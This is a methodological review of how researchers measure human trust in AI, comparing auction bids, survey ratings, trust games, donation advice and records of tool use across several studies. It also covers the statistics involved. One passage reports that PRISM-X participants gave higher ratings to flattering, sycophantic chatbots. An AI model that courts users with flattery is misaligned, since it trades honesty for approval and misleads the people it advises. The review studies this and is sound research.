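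Loss aversion may not fully explain the gap between buying and selling prices. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) cites evidence that the gap is not tied to how strongly people avoid losses when they gamble. In the model it proposes, the gap shrinks as a transaction becomes more familiar or more like an ordinary market purchase. People are used to buying monthly subscriptions to AI but not to being paid to go without it. Buyers' limited budgets can also widen the gap.

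A New York Fed survey shows a gap of this kind for training in AI. Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog, reports that workers without such training would give up 11.4% of their salary on average for a job that offered it, while workers who already had it wanted 24.2% more pay to take a job without it. However, these were different people, and those with training may have sought it because they valued it more. To measure the gap, a researcher would have to give access to a randomly chosen half of a group, then compare what those people would accept to give it up with what the others would bid for it.

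## How bids are analysed

Suppose people bid 40 cents on average for an AI's help after watching a demonstration, and 35 cents without one. An analyst needs the 5-cent difference and a measure of how much it could vary by chance to tell whether the demonstration changed the bids. She needs bids at several known success rates to tell whether bids track the AI's performance. To tell whether people pay too much, she also needs to know what the help was worth, which the bids alone don't show.

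### Several bids from one person

Anthis and colleagues collected eight bids from each of 577 people, or 4,616 in all. These are not 4,616 separate pieces of evidence, because someone who dislikes gambling will bid low on all eight diagrams. The mixed-effects model they used allows for this by giving each person a term of her own. In its simplest form,

bid = α + βT + u + e.

T is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for everyone else, so β is the effect of the treatment. u is the gap between a person's usual bid and her group's average, and e is the gap between one of her bids and her usual bid.

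Suppose average bids vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 cents, and each person's bids vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 8 cents. With 200 people in each group and eight bids from each person, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 1.5 cents. An analyst who treated all 3,200 bids as independent would report 0.6 cents, and would find a statistically significant effect at the 5% level 44% of the time when the treatment did nothing.

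Another solution is to run an ordinary regression with clustered standard errors, which allow for any correlation among one person's bids. Hanaki and colleagues combined the two methods in their second experiment, where each student bid 20 times.

The same problem arises when researchers give a treatment to a whole session. In the first stock-forecast experiment, each of the 17 sessions offered advice from only one source. A news story about AI that put one session's students in a generous mood would have raised all of their bids. Hanaki and colleagues therefore clustered their standard errors by session, but the comparison between the algorithm and the experts uses only 11 sessions, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. A more cautious analysis would average the bids in each session and compare the six algorithm averages with the five expert averages.

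Fu and Hanaki gave everyone in a session the same articles, so the difficulty of the task varied by session, but they clustered their accuracy estimates by person rather than by session. When participants work at separate computers, the software can often avoid this problem by assigning treatments individually.

### Bids at zero and at the maximum

Bids can't go below zero, and most studies also set a maximum, so bids may cluster at both limits. In the first stock experiment, 20 of 101 students bid zero for other students' forecasts. Four bid the maximum for the algorithm's forecasts, and four did so for the experts' forecasts.

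The Tobit model assumes that each person has an underlying value, v, which can lie outside the range of allowed bids. If the maximum bid is M, a person bids 0 when v is below 0, M when v is above M, and v otherwise. The model estimates how a treatment affects v.

Treating bids at the limits as censored makes sense at the top of the scale, since someone who bids the maximum of 10 points might have paid 12. At the bottom, it makes sense only if the AI's help can be worth less than nothing. An AI's attempt at a diagram can have negative value because the buyer has to write a prompt. But a student can ignore a stock forecast, so its value to her can't be much below zero, and a bid of zero may accurately reflect that value.

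A two-part model makes no assumption about negative values. It separates the decision to bid anything from the amount:

average bid = share who bid more than zero × average bid among those people.

In the first stock experiment, students bid 1.2 points less on average for other students' forecasts than for experts'. If as few people had bid zero for the students' forecasts as for the experts', the average bid for the students' forecasts would have been 3.47 instead of 3.02. More than a third of the gap therefore comes from people who wouldn't pay anything for the students' forecasts.

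The amounts of positive bids are harder to interpret, because the people who bid more than zero are no longer a randomly assigned group. If a treatment leads doubters to bid 5 cents instead of nothing, the average positive bid may fall even though nobody has bid less. Comparing averages that include the zeros is a safer way to test whether a treatment changed the average bid.

*Artificial Aesthetics* lists a Tobit model in its analysis but does not report the estimates. It does report a quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen point in the distribution of bids, such as the 25th percentile, changes with other variables. Each additional point for style was associated with a $2.26 increase in the 25th percentile of bids (p = 0.025), but style had no significant association with high bids. Karim infers that budget-conscious users care about style. The evidence for this is weak because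 testing several percentiles gave the analysis several chances to produce a significant result. People may also bid low for reasons unrelated to their budgets.

### What a zero bid can mean

A person may bid zero because the AI's help is worth nothing to her. Or she may want the help but refuse on principle to pay for AI, which economists call a protest bid. She may also have misunderstood the rule and opened at zero as if haggling. Some zeros aren't bids, such as those the software in the first stock experiment recorded when students ran out of time. Hanaki and colleagues removed three of these.

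Follow-up questions can separate the reasons for a zero bid. A researcher could first ask whether the person would take the help for free. If she says no, either the help has no value to her or she objects to using AI at all. If she says yes, the researcher could ask whether she would pay one cent. If she would, she should not have bid zero, so she probably misunderstood the rule or answered carelessly. If she would not, she may be protesting, and the researcher can ask her why.

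Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness-to-Pay*, used a similar check when they sold water filters to households in northern Ghana. After each bid, the surveyor asked whether the respondent would still want to buy if the price came out slightly higher. If she said yes, she could raise her bid, and the surveyor asked again until she no longer wanted to change it. This check can catch confused bids of any size, and software could run it in a study of AI.

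A bidder's other answers can also help explain a zero bid. Anthis and colleagues asked how hard each diagram seemed, and one of the options was that the AI tool could not draw it with any prompt. A zero bid from someone who chose that option is probably a real judgement of the tool.

An analyst interested in trust has a reason to exclude protest bids, because they don't show that the bidder expects the AI to fail. But the treatment may have caused the protest. If an AI label leads 10% of people to bid zero on principle, removing them leaves the labelled group with unusually few opponents of AI. It is better to report the result both with and without protest bids.

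### Sensitivity and calibration

Sensitivity is how much bids change when the AI's true success rate changes. Calibration is how close bids are to the actual value of the AI's help, measured as the bid minus that value. In the invented data below, two groups bid on attempts by three AI tools, and a successful attempt pays $1.

| True success rate | Actual value | Group A's average bid | Group B's average bid |
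|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 cents | 22 cents | 66 cents |
| 70% | 70 cents | 38 cents | 72 cents |
| 90% | 90 cents | 60 cents | 72 cents |

Group A's bids rise by 38 cents as the success rate rises by 40 percentage points, so its sensitivity is 0.95 cents per point. This is close to the ideal of 1 cent per point, because each point adds a cent to the value of an attempt. But its bids are 28, 32 and 30 cents too low, so its average calibration error is −30 cents. Group A is sensitive but badly calibrated, as people might be if they understood the tools well but treated their bids as opening offers.

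Group B's bids rise by only 6 cents, a sensitivity of 0.15. Its errors of +16, +2 and −18 cents average to zero, so the group is well calibrated on average, but it hardly distinguishes a good tool from a poor one. A researcher who tested only the 50% tool would conclude that Group B overvalues AI, and one who tested only the 90% tool would conclude that it undervalues AI. Studies should therefore report the error at each success rate as well as the average.

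In the diagram experiment, bids were only about 30% as sensitive as the risk-neutral benchmark. To measure calibration there, researchers should use the success rate of participants' own prompts, because that rate determined what an attempt was worth to them. For advice, the actual value is the improvement in the buyer's score. The break-even bid is a more lenient standard.

Nobody knows the actual value of something like a subscription, so researchers can compare bids with ordinary purchases instead. Berry and colleagues randomly assigned about half their respondents to a take-it-or-leave-it offer at 2, 4 or 6 Ghanaian cedis. At each price, more people accepted the offer than had bid at least that much under the random-price rule. The gaps were 18, 16 and 10 percentage points, as if everyone had bid about 1 cedi too little, a large error given the median bid of 2.5 cedis. The gap was widest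 among the most risk-averse people.

A model based on the bids correctly predicted 76% of other people's responses to the fixed offers, compared with 74% for a model based on fixed offers. Always guessing the more common response would have been right 56% of the time.

### What the random price adds

The random price also creates an experiment. Among people who make the same bid, the draw alone decides who gets the AI's help, so the two groups should be alike in skill, motivation and trust. Let B be a person's bid, P the price she draws, and Y an outcome such as her test score. The average effect of access among people who bid b is

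E[Y | B = b, P ≤ b] − E[Y | B = b, P > b],

where E means the average for people who meet the conditions after the bar.

Suppose 200 people bid for an AI's help with a test, and each price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50 cents. Half bid 20 cents and half bid 40.

| Bid | People who got the AI | Their average score | People who didn't | Their average score | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
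| 20 cents | 40 | 82 | 60 | 80 | +2 |
| 40 cents | 80 | 62 | 20 | 54 | +8 |

The AI helped both groups, and it helped the high bidders more. But people who found the test difficult bid more, so they make up most of those who got the AI. If the analyst ignores the bids and compares everyone who had the AI with everyone who didn't, the average is 68.7 with the AI and 73.5 without it, and the AI seems to do harm.

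Chassang, Padro I Miquel and Snowberg (2012), in *Selective Trials*, developed the theory behind this use of bids. They studied experiments whose results depend on participants' effort, which researchers usually can't observe. For example, a new seed may fail because it is poor or because farmers expected little from it and didn't look after it. Selective trials, in which participants' choices affect their chance of treatment, can help separate the effects of the treatment from those of effort.

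Berry and colleagues applied the idea to their water filters. A month after the sale, the filters had cut the share of young children with recent diarrhoea by about a third, with little difference between high and low bidders. A year later, the filters appeared to be harmful on average, with the harm concentrated among households that had bid less than the median. Those households were also less likely to be using the filter. Filtered water was ready to drink in about 35% of buyers' homes at a bid of 2 cedis, and 59% at a bid of 4. The low bidders may have stopped maintaining their filters without resuming their earlier precautions.

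Few people make exactly the same bid, so Berry and colleagues estimated the effect at each bid from people with similar bids, giving more weight to the closest ones. The method also assumes that the price affects the outcome only by determining who gets access. This assumption would fail if people who paid more used the filter more carefully to get their money's worth, but Berry and colleagues found no sign of that.

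Researchers can't compare people with and without the AI at a given bid if everyone who makes that bid gets the same result. For example, if prices run from 1 to 50 cents, nobody who bids zero gets the AI and everyone who bids 50 cents does. To avoid this, a researcher could give everyone a small chance of free access and a small chance of no access, whatever they bid. Honest bidding would still be the best strategy, because the bid wouldn't affect either chance.

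Researchers can also use a random price to test whether windfall money inflates bids. The respondents in Ghana received 1 cedi in coins and used it to practise bidding on a bar of soap. The random price determined how much money the soap buyers had left. Among people who had bid the same amount for soap, Berry and colleagues found no link between this leftover money and bids for the filter. A larger windfall might have had more effect.

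### Who gets to use the AI and learn about it

People who bid more receive the AI's advice more often, so they also learn more about it. In the first stock experiment, a student who bid 5 points received five of the ten forecasts on average, while one who bid zero received none. An analysis of how experience changed later bids therefore had to exclude everyone who never received advice, and the students who trusted the advice least were the most likely to be excluded. Of the 102 students offered other students' forecasts, 29 were excluded for this reason.

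Hanaki and colleagues found that students who received more forecasts later cut their bids by more. Experience may not be the reason, since these students' first bids could have been unusually high. Comparing students who made the same first bid would settle this. Among those who first bid 5, most would receive between three and seven forecasts, depending only on luck. If those who received more forecasts still cut their bids by more, experience must be the reason. The published regressions include the number of forecasts but not the first bid.

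The second experiment avoided unequal learning by giving everyone the same feedback.

Fu and Hanaki drew a new price for every article, so most students had help with some articles and not with others. This let them compare each student with herself when they calculated earnings, but their regressions of accuracy on access don't account for the bid. Students with help removed less of their initial error, which could therefore be partly because high bidders were worse at revising their estimates, with or without help. Adding the bid to the regressions would be a simple way to check this.

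### Planning for small differences

Average bids for AI often differ by only a few cents, while individual bids vary much more. If bids have standard deviation σ, a study with one bid per person needs about 16σ²/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level. The table uses 17 cents for σ, roughly the figure in the diagram experiment. The last column assumes the same spread within and between people as in the earlier example.

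| Difference to detect | People per group, one bid each | People per group, eight bids each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 182 | 147 |
| 3 cents | 505 | 407 |
| 2 cents | 1,135 | 915 |

Collecting eight bids from each person instead of one reduces the number of people needed by only a fifth, because most of the variation is between people. Measuring predictors of that variation beforehand can help. In Ghana, household characteristics explained 5% of the variation in filter bids, and adding the practice bid for soap raised this to 21%. In a study of AI, a bid on a plain lottery before the treatment might serve the same purpose.

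Anthis and colleagues planned their study to detect differences of about 5 cents, but they found differences of 2 or 3 cents between neighbouring error rates. With their standard errors, a true difference of 2 cents would have reached significance only about half the time. Fu and Hanaki aimed for 41 students per group, which would let them detect a difference of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. That was enough to detect the large gap between the detector and the peer, but they could easily have missed a moderate effect of task difficulty on bids.

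A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a treatment has no effect. To claim that any effect is too small to matter, researchers should choose a margin before collecting data and check that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within it. Suppose a label lowers bids by 1 cent, with a standard error of 1.3 cents. The interval runs from a drop of about 3.1 cents to a rise of 1.1. This supports a claim of no meaningful effect with the 5-cent margin used in the diagram experiment, but not with a 2-cent margin. The margin should be smaller than any effect the researchers would want to know about. With one bid per person and a 3-cent margin, researchers need about 550 people in each group for an 80% chance of supporting the claim, even if the true effect is zero.

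Researchers also need a rule for people who fail comprehension checks. Conlon and Schwardmann excluded anyone with more than three wrong answers, while Fu and Hanaki made students repeat each question until they got it right. Excluding people can remove noise, but the checks should come before the treatment. Otherwise, a confusing treatment could make more people fail, and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. A sensible plan is to analyse everyone first, then repeat the analysis without those who failed.

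### What a paper should report

Readers need several details to judge what a set of bids means:

- The range and distribution of prices, and what participants knew about them. Erlei and colleagues showed bidders their chance of buying at each bid, while Berry and colleagues did not tell respondents the distribution.
- Whether the researchers carried out the trades, and how many buyers backed out. In Ghana, 269 of the 272 people who drew a low enough price completed the purchase.
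- The share of bids at zero and at the maximum, with the reasons people gave for bidding zero.
- The size of the endowment, whether participants earned it, and whether they could keep what they didn't spend.
- The number of people who failed each comprehension check, and the results with and without them.
- Whether the researchers assigned treatments to individuals or to sessions, and how many of each there were.
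- The actual value of the AI's help, where the researchers can calculate it.

When researchers publish individual bids, others can check the analysis. Anthis and colleagues posted their data and code, so another researcher could test whether their surprising result for people who follow little AI news still holds when the standard errors account for each person making eight bids.

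## How bids compare with surveys, stated confidence and observed use

If bids measure trust well, people who say they trust an AI system should bid more for its help, and people who bid more should rely on it more afterwards. But two measures can agree without either one measuring trust. Suppose a woman uses two chatbots, one charming and one accurate. She rates the charming one higher and bids more for it because she enjoys it more, but she would let only the accurate one check her tax return.

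Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because noise alone can produce it. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't error. If two measures have reliabilities a and b, and the true correlation between the things they measure is r, a researcher will see a correlation of about

r × √(a × b).

If trust and the value people place on an AI's help have a true correlation of 0.8, a survey scale with reliability 0.8 and a single bid with reliability 0.4 would have an observed correlation of only 0.45. A researcher might conclude that surveys and bids measure largely different things, even though much of the shortfall comes from noise in the bids.

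The relationship between stated trust and use can also depend on whom the researcher compares. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much trust people expressed in an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, but negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within groups that saw different explanations. Both could be true if the groups differed a lot, with those that trusted the AI more also following it much more often.

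### Four chatbots, rated and priced by the same people

In *PRISM-X*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected ratings, rankings, bids and records of behaviour from 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier. The researchers used the earlier ratings to train two versions of a small language model. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned each person's own preferences. Participants compared both with the ordinary model and with a model given a written description of the participant.

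Each person completed four rounds, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent one message to all four models, identified only by letters, and picked the best reply. They then chatted with the models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and bid between $0 and $10 for a week's subscription to each. The average bid was $2.96, and 18.2% of bids were zero.

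| Model | Share of first replies chosen as best | Rating, compared with the ordinary model | Bid, compared with the ordinary model | Odds of getting the person's next message first, compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 | 1.14 times |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 | 1.06 times (not significant) |
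| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 | 1.11 times (not significant) |

The models came in the same order by average bid as by average rating. Within a round, a person's highest bid and highest rating went to the same model 72.3% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance among four models. People's ratings and rankings agreed on the best model about as often (68.8%), although both measured preference.

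We would expect this if people treated the bid as another rating. They entered the bid and the rating at the end of the same conversation, and may have tried to make them consistent. Kirk and colleagues never supplied the promised subscriptions. They call the bids hypothetical and recommend that future studies use real stakes.

Preferring a chatbot is also different from trusting it. Participants lost nothing if a model was wrong, and some of what they rewarded had little to do with accuracy. They gave higher ratings to models that wrote longer replies and to models that were more sycophantic, meaning flattering and excessively agreeable. Each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher, even after the researchers accounted for length. Flattery is a reason to be wary of an adviser, but participants probably bid more for it too, since their bids closely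 followed their ratings.

When a model's first reply was an error message, its rating fell by about 56 points and the bid for it fell by $2.57. An error message is obvious, however, and the experiment didn't measure how people responded to mistakes they can't see, which are the main reason they need trust.

Bids depended more on the person than ratings did. After the researchers accounted for the model, the topic and the breakdowns, differences between people made up 62% of the remaining variation in bids, compared with 23% for ratings. This is unsurprising because incomes and usual subscription prices vary widely across 52 countries. These differences mattered little here because everyone judged all four models. Relative to the variation within one person's answers, the model trained on a participant's own ratings raised ratings and bids by similar amounts, 0.26 and 0.28 standard deviations.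 But if each participant had judged only one model, a study using bids would have needed about 75% more people than one using ratings to detect the same improvement.

Agreement with behaviour was much weaker. Stated preferences, including bids, gave the same top model as behaviour only about 30–39% of the time. The behavioural measures were which model a person wrote to first after reading the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each model.

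Message counts are a poor measure of reliance, so their weak match with the bids isn't strong evidence against the bids. The researchers had told participants to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, which evened out the number of messages across models. People may also send more messages when a conversation goes badly. They sent almost two more messages to models that failed after the first reply, yet rated those models about 9 points lower. Some may have been trying to get the model working again, although longer conversations also gave a model more chances to fail.

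### A trust game with a chatbot

Researchers can also have people risk money on an AI without selling them anything. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each person chatted about everyday topics, such as food, with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The first was plain, with a robot icon and a factual tone. The second had a human name and an informal style, the third was warm and asked personal follow-up questions, and the fourth combined the second and third.

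Participants then answered survey questions such as "How much do you trust the AI system?" and played a trust game. Each received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how much to return. Participants knew that the AI played to maximise its own points.

People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 higher than the plain one on a five-point scale of humanlikeness, and they sent it more messages. But they entrusted it with almost exactly as many points as the plain version (p = 0.97), and further tests ruled out a difference larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either.

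Neither the survey nor the game detected a change in trust, but this is weak evidence that they measure the same thing. The humanlike features didn't change how competent people thought the chatbot was, so trust may not have changed.

In Brazil, humanlike features raised self-reported trust, while in Japan, the version with a human name and informal style lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe no matching changes in the points people sent. The country results are exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country. With six outcomes, six countries and three humanlike versions, there are 108 comparisons, and about five would be significant at the 5% level even if the features had no effect.

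A risk-neutral participant's best bid on an AI's success rises steadily with the chance she gives it, but in a trust game she should usually send either everything or nothing. If she expects the AI to return a share s of the tripled points, sending x points gains her x(3s − 1) on average, so she should send all 100 points if she expects more than a third back and none if she expects less. People who send 50 points may be cautious, or may just think half is a reasonable amount.

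Sending points to the AI in the game also depends on trust in its generosity, whereas buying an attempt at a diagram depends on trust in its ability. A participant who believed everything the chatbot told her about cooking might report high trust in its information but send it no points, because she expected a program that tries to gain points to keep them all.

### Advice about a donation

Ratings and behaviour diverged much more clearly in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. They entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97. Each person talked to ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody, and then said how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

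People rated the AI's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 on average and the human advisers' at 4.35, a gap of 0.92 standard deviations. But they gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant. People were about equally confident in their decisions after either kind of advice.

The trust ratings may have been sincere even though donations did not clearly differ, because the two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same thing. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers suggested £35.90, so a person who trusted one far more than the other would still donate much the same amount. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in donations runs from about £8 less after talking to the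 AI to about £3 more.

A better test would randomly vary what the advisers recommend. Suppose AI and human advisers each suggest £20 to some people and £60 to others. If the higher suggestion raises donations by £12 when it comes from the AI and by £6 when it comes from a person, people rely more on the AI.

The trust ratings may also reflect a good general impression of the AI. Among people it advised, ratings of its trustworthiness correlated at 0.80 with ratings of its rationality and at 0.76 with ratings of the advice's quality. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and told people more about the charity. Many participants may have been grateful for the effort and rated it highly on everything.

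A donation tells us less about the value of advice than a bid would. Participants didn't pay for the conversation, and it couldn't help them find the correct donation because there wasn't one. How much someone gives also depends mainly on how generous they are, so they might believe everything the AI said about malaria and still keep the money. If the researchers had sold a second conversation with the same AI, the bids would have shown whether people who rated the AI highly also valued talking to it.

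### What people do once they have the tool

Two people who would pay the same for an AI tool may use it very differently. For example, one programmer might have a coding assistant build an entire feature and never read the result, while another might ask it about a single function and rewrite the answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of an AI's text ends up in the finished work. One measure is edit distance, the number of changes a person makes divided by the length of the text. If an AI drafts a 200-word email and the user changes 20 words, the distance is about 0.1. They also suggest comparing the meaning of sentences and paragraphs, which would detect when someone rewords a draft but keeps its ideas. Both measures could be tracked over a whole conversation, as they also suggest.

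A small edit distance may mean that the user checked every line and found little to fix, or that she didn't read the output. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend recording whether people check, for example by clicking on sources, and planting errors in controlled studies. Suppose two people each accept 90% of an AI's correct statements, but one accepts 85% of the planted errors and the other accepts 20%. The second person is much better at telling good output from bad, but a bid made before seeing the output can't measure that difference.

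Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, instead estimate how much work a person hands over. Their software records keystrokes and screenshots, and divides the session into n steps. For each step that involved AI, a language model describes how an average person would have done it by hand. Replacing the AI-assisted steps with these longer sequences gives m steps in total, and the score is the share of steps saved:

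offloading score = (m − n) / m.

If a programmer takes ten steps, two of them with AI, and each of those two would have taken six steps by hand, then m is 8 + 12 = 20 and her score is 0.5.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance programmers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked, half of them in one hour and half in four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a good measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four (p = 0.018). The one-hour group also reused the AI's output unchanged in 26% of their interactions with it, compared with 12% for the four-hour group.

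The researchers argue that their score detects reliance better than simpler measures, but the evidence for this is thin. The share of AI-written code in the final program was 15% in the one-hour group and 5% in the other, a difference that might easily have been significant too with more than 40 people (p = 0.072). They also compared their score with a survey question about mental effort, which isn't a close substitute for trust or reliance. The score itself depends on a language model's estimate of how an average person would have worked, so an expert who could have written the code in two steps would get the same score as a beginner who needed ten.

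Padmakumar and colleagues also asked the programmers ten questions about how their own programs worked. Those with higher offloading scores understood their code slightly less well, with a correlation of −0.15. Leaving out a group who had high offloading scores but understood their code well strengthened this to −0.44, though removing people who don't fit a pattern naturally makes it look stronger. Heavy use of an AI can also be a way of learning from it. Several people in that group had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described going back and forth with it over the plan.

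None of these measures isolates trust. The programmers with one hour presumably had the same opinion of their tools as those with four, but less time to do the work themselves. Their bids would probably have risen too, because help is worth more to someone in a hurry. Records of use are also incomplete. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a chat log contains what a user typed next but leaves her private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

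### The results side by side

The table covers the studies that compared a bid, or another choice with money involved, with at least one other measure.

| Study | Choice | Surveys and ratings | Stated confidence | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRISM-X* | Hypothetical bid | Agreed on the best model 72% of the time | – | Agreed on the top model 30–39% of the time |
| Anthis and colleagues | Real bid | Failures on easy diagrams lowered ratings of AI's usefulness, but not clearly bids | – | – |
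| Hanaki and colleagues | Real bid | – | People more confident in their own forecasts bid less, as expected | No link in the first experiment; in the second, a weak link for the algorithm and almost none for experts |
| Fu and Hanaki | Real bid | – | No consistent link with overestimating the AI's accuracy | – |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Real bid | Agreed: people bid more for games they rated higher | – | – |
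| Abel and Johnson | Real bid | People who rated the story higher bid more, but the AI label lowered only the ratings | – | The label changed neither bids nor reading time |
| *Artificial Aesthetics* | Hypothetical bid | No clear link | – | – |
| *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* | Hypothetical payment | Trust went with paying something, but not with the amount | – | – |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Trust game | Neither changed significantly overall | – | People sent more messages but no more points |
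| Maier and colleagues | Real donation | People rated the AI much higher but donated similar amounts | Neither differed between AI and human advice | – |

Bids agree most closely with ratings when people judge several finished products or chatbots they have already tried, but trust matters least in those cases. Agreement is weaker when people bid for help whose quality they can't yet see.

Stated confidence has the fewest entries, although it should be the easiest measure to compare with a bid when the task has a fixed reward.

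### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it captures | Cost | Main bias | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey scale | A person's attitude to an AI system | Seconds per question | A good general impression raises every answer, and exaggerating is free | Detecting small changes in attitude, or following attitudes over time |
| Stated confidence | How likely a person thinks she or the AI is to be right | Seconds per answer, plus small payments if accuracy earns money | Overconfidence | Comparing beliefs with actual accuracy |
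| Bid | What the AI's help is worth to a person | Instructions, comprehension checks, real money and a large sample | Misbidding, caution and taste | Comparing randomly assigned groups on a task with a known reward |
| Shift rate, or share of advice accepted | How far advice changes an answer | Two answers to each question | People may follow free advice that they don't value | Forecasts and other questions with clear answers |
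| Records of work | How much people hand over, and how much they check | Hours of recorded work per person, and some loss of privacy | Convenience and time pressure | Writing, programming and other long tasks |

A researcher who wants to know whether a warning label makes people doubt a chatbot could start with a survey, which is cheap and can detect a small change. Finding out whether the doubt is strong enough to drive customers away requires bids or real sales. None of these methods would show whether the label makes people check the chatbot's answers. For that, the researcher needs records of people's work or a test of whether they catch errors planted in the answers.

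Using several measures on the same people helps only if one measure doesn't affect the next. In the experiment by Bregolin and colleagues, people bought less advice when they had to estimate the adviser's quality first. A survey just before a bid could have a similar effect, or could encourage people to bid in line with their answers. Researchers could check for these effects by randomising the order of the measures.

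### Are costly choices better evidence of trust?

Costly choices may measure trust better than surveys because a buyer loses money if the AI fails, which gives her at least some reason to think about whether it will. Someone who ticks "trust completely" in a survey may just want to seem open-minded, or may have enjoyed the conversation.

Defenders of surveys can reply that trust is a state of mind, and that a bid also reflects income, caution, taste and confusion about the rules. Some evidence also supports surveys. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use AI, describes work by McGrath and colleagues on a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy an AI system was, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system.

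*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) links trust scores to a change in people's decisions, rather than to their stated intention to rely on an AI, which is just another survey answer. Participants said whether they approved of an expert's view, talked to an AI, and then decided again. In every group, 38% to 44% switched from approval to rejection. People who rated the AI as more competent were somewhat more likely to be swayed (p = 0.040), while the other kinds of trust in the survey had no significant effect. Researchers who want to predict reliance from a survey should therefore ask about competence separately, because averaging all kinds of trust could hide the link.

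The diagram and short-story experiments give some support for using surveys. In both, a treatment changed people's ratings but did not clearly change their bids, which suggests that surveys can detect small changes with fewer people. The bids were too noisy to show that surveys also detect beliefs that have no effect on bids.

If bids are better evidence of trust than surveys, they should better predict whether people later depend on an AI. None of the studies in the table shows this, which is a larger gap in the case for costly choices. Hanaki and colleagues found at most a weak link between real bids and use. *PRISM-X* collected ratings, bids and behaviour from the same people, but the bids were hypothetical and the behaviour wasn't really reliance. The donation study doesn't answer the question either, because people had no reason to act differently on two nearly identical recommendations.

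Researchers could directly test whether bids measure trust better than surveys do. They could let people try AI assistants of varying accuracy, ask how competent each assistant seems, and take real bids for its help with a paid task. They would then give the assistant to a random half of the participants regardless of their bids, so that low bidders were included, and plant errors in its work. If bids predicted who accepted the errors better than the survey did, people who favor bids would have the evidence they now lack. If the survey predicted this equally well, most researchers would not need to run an auction.
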